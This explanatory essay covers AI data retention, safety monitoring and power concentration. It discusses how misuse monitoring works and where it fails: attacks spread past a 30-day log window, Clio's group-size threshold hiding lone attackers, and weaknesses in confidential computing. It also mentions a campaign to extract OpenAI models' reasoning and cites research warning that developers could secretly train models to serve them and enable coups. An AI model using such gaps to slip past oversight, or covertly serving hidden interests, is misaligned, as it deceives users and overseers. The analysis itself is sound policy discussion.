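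The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after more than four months. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the company still had to store some chats from April to September 2025. It kept them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

The publishers also obtained an order for 20 million conversations, which OpenAI had drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The company offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those. A magistrate judge rejected the offer, and a district judge upheld the decision over OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Dane Stuckey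 of OpenAI wrote that the company had removed identifying details. Removing such details protects people less if they described their illness, employer and home town in the same conversation.

Both orders affected ordinary ChatGPT users but exempted customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The first also exempted businesses whose contracts provide for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their questions or the answers and so cannot be made to hand them over to a court. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data.

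### Thirty days or nothing

Providers have a safety reason to keep conversations, because some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has therefore kept all questions to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this applied even to businesses that had zero-retention arrangements and to customers using the models through another company's cloud. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, blocks requests to Fable 5 unless the customer agrees to share data with the provider.

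Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can open one if, for example, software has flagged it, and the system records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the conversation or the law requires it to keep the data. An order like the one against OpenAI could therefore force Anthropic to keep the data longer.

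A 30-day log would have covered nearly all of the July 2026 campaign to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models, which lasted about four weeks. If an attacker spread the same work over three months, the log would hold at most about a third of it at any time.

Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI took advantage of this in August by promising, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), to keep zero retention for eligible business customers. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across conversations without showing the conversations to OpenAI's staff.

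Anthropic then offered a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 large customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how businesses can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software scans them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, though Anthropic reserves the right in *Covered Models* to withdraw this option.

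| | Where conversations are stored | Who receives an alert | Who can read the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic | A few approved reviewers at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption key | The customer in full; OpenAI learns only the type and severity | The customer |

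Sending alerts to the customer works well if a thief has stolen a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but badly if the customer is a front company, because the company would be investigating itself. Anthropic still screens every request as it arrives and can enforce its rules. OpenAI can suspend an account based on an alert, but it has to decide without seeing what the customer wrote. Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible businesses, which should exclude many front companies but also gives large customers better privacy than everyone else.

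### Studying conversations in bulk

A provider can learn a lot about how people use its models without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic described one method, called Clio, in December 2024:

1. A model summarises each conversation and is told to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without personal details.
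4. The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations.
5. Analysts browse the remaining groups, which might have titles such as "help with debugging websites".

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, but many had the same structure.

The fourth step protects privacy but can hide the most dangerous users. If the system discards any group with fewer than 100 people, and 20 people ask about nerve agents, analysts will either never see that group or find it merged into a larger one about chemistry. Clio therefore suits large campaigns and general trends better than lone attackers. To act on a suspicious group, a provider has to trace it to particular accounts, which Anthropic lets authorised safety staff do. Those users then have no more privacy than they would in an ordinary investigation.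 Clio also needs stored conversations, so it does not work for customers with zero retention.

### Hiding content from the provider

Confidential computing offers stronger protection because the processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area that even the computer's administrators cannot read. The processor also signs a statement of which program is running there, so a customer can check the program before sending any data.

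A provider that runs its model this way cannot read the conversations it is supposed to screen. The obvious remedy is to run the screening software inside the sealed area too. The software reads everything, blocks dangerous requests and reports only that it has found, say, a serious cyber risk. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, argues that such systems can support strong safeguards without routine access by staff, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

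Appeals are difficult because most alerts will be false if attackers are rare, and a customer has to hand over its conversation to prove its innocence. With ordinary screening, a reviewer can already read the conversation and clear an innocent customer in minutes. The provider also has to update its screening software often, because attackers keep finding new tricks. Customers would have to check each version, since a careless or malicious update could leak everything.

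The system also has to store some information to connect a request on Monday with another on Friday. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks OpenAI's design is feasible but will be hard to verify. The sealed area also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers that used several makers' confidential-computing features. They needed physical access to the machines, which a data centre's owner always has.

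### Who can switch it off?

A provider can end its service even if conversations are kept secret. When the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, customers abroad lost them for almost three weeks over a dispute they had no part in. A company that builds its products on one model may not be able to wait that long.

A provider can also change a service without ending it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that Anthropic can block questions about hacking, biology or chemistry, or pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but a security team that doesn't notice the switch may put too much trust in a worse answer.

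Chips raise the same fear if buyers suspect the seller can control them remotely. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling H20s to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no evidence of either, and Beijing had another reason to discourage purchases because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

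The worry was still reasonable, because a buyer cannot easily inspect billions of transistors and some proposals for governing AI would deliberately add a way to stop a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with small locks spread across the chip. Each lock would recognise the licence issuer's signature using a key stored in permanent memory during manufacture, so a buyer could not later choose a different issuer. Whoever holds the matching secret key could stop the chip by not renewing its licence. Published designs would help outsiders look for hidden functions, but a buyer would still have to establish that the factory had followed the design.

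### The Pentagon and Claude

Dependence on a provider can alarm even the provider's home government. In 2024 the US Defense Department (now the Department of War) adopted Anthropic's Claude for some of its military work. Anthropic would not agree to Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the department exclude it from contracts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the court's account of how the dispute began.

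On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

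In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different result on a parallel designation under another law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech and called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

Both sides have a point about dependence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it. That is a good argument against punishing the company, but a customer that already relies on the model still faces the risk.

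The ruling concerns one American law and binds no other country, but it may lead foreign governments to ask why they should rely on American models if the Pentagon can treat an American supplier's influence as a danger. They can reduce the risk by holding the weights themselves, although a developer could still have trained unwanted behaviour into the model before delivery. If they do hold the weights, nobody outside can supervise what they do with them.

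### Power in a few hands

Suppose a government allows only a few trusted holders to have AI chips and model weights, and reads nobody's messages. Everyone else would keep their privacy but have very little power. The holders could design weapons, find flaws in other countries' computer systems, and do scientific research faster than anyone outside could follow.

Computing is already concentrated. Gomes cites a 2024 survey by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which found that only 30 countries hosted public cloud centres with AI chips, while more than 160 had none. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions where cloud companies offered such chips. Possession controls can make this inequality last by stopping other countries from buying the chips, though they did not cause most of it.

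Running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024, but lower prices don't end dependence. Gomes argues that a country that can afford a foreign model still may not be able to train its own or adapt the foreign one to its language and laws. It has exchanged dependence on foreign hardware for dependence on a foreign provider. Cheap access to an older model also gives little protection against someone with exclusive use of a newer one.

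The danger exists inside countries too. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. They warned that a head of state or company executive with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to plan and carry out a coup. Developers could also secretly train a model to serve their own interests, and it would still do so after other institutions adopted it. No one has attempted a coup with AI, and the argument assumes systems that can replace a large part of a government's staff. But a rule that limits the best models to one company or ministry would create this exclusive access.

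Companies are aware of the problem. OpenAI (2026) lists "Democratization" first among the principles behind its policy agenda. But customers have no vote on a company's principles, and the company can change them.

Use controls can spread the benefits of AI more widely, because people who aren't allowed to hold a model can still work with it. The holder keeps control, though, and sets the terms. A small foreign university has no influence comparable to that of the firms that helped Anthropic design its new safeguards. Those firms included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

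Adding more holders would reduce the concentration but increase the risk of theft. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 5% with one holder to 23% with five holders of equally dangerous models. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee faced a similar problem in 1946 and proposed distributing the international authority's nuclear plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its own territory.

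Governments could also divide the power to grant and withdraw access. For example, a chip licence could require signatures from any two of three countries. No country acting alone could then stop another's chips or secretly authorise a forbidden project. If one refused to renew another's licence, the other two could still renew it. Two countries could still act together against the third.
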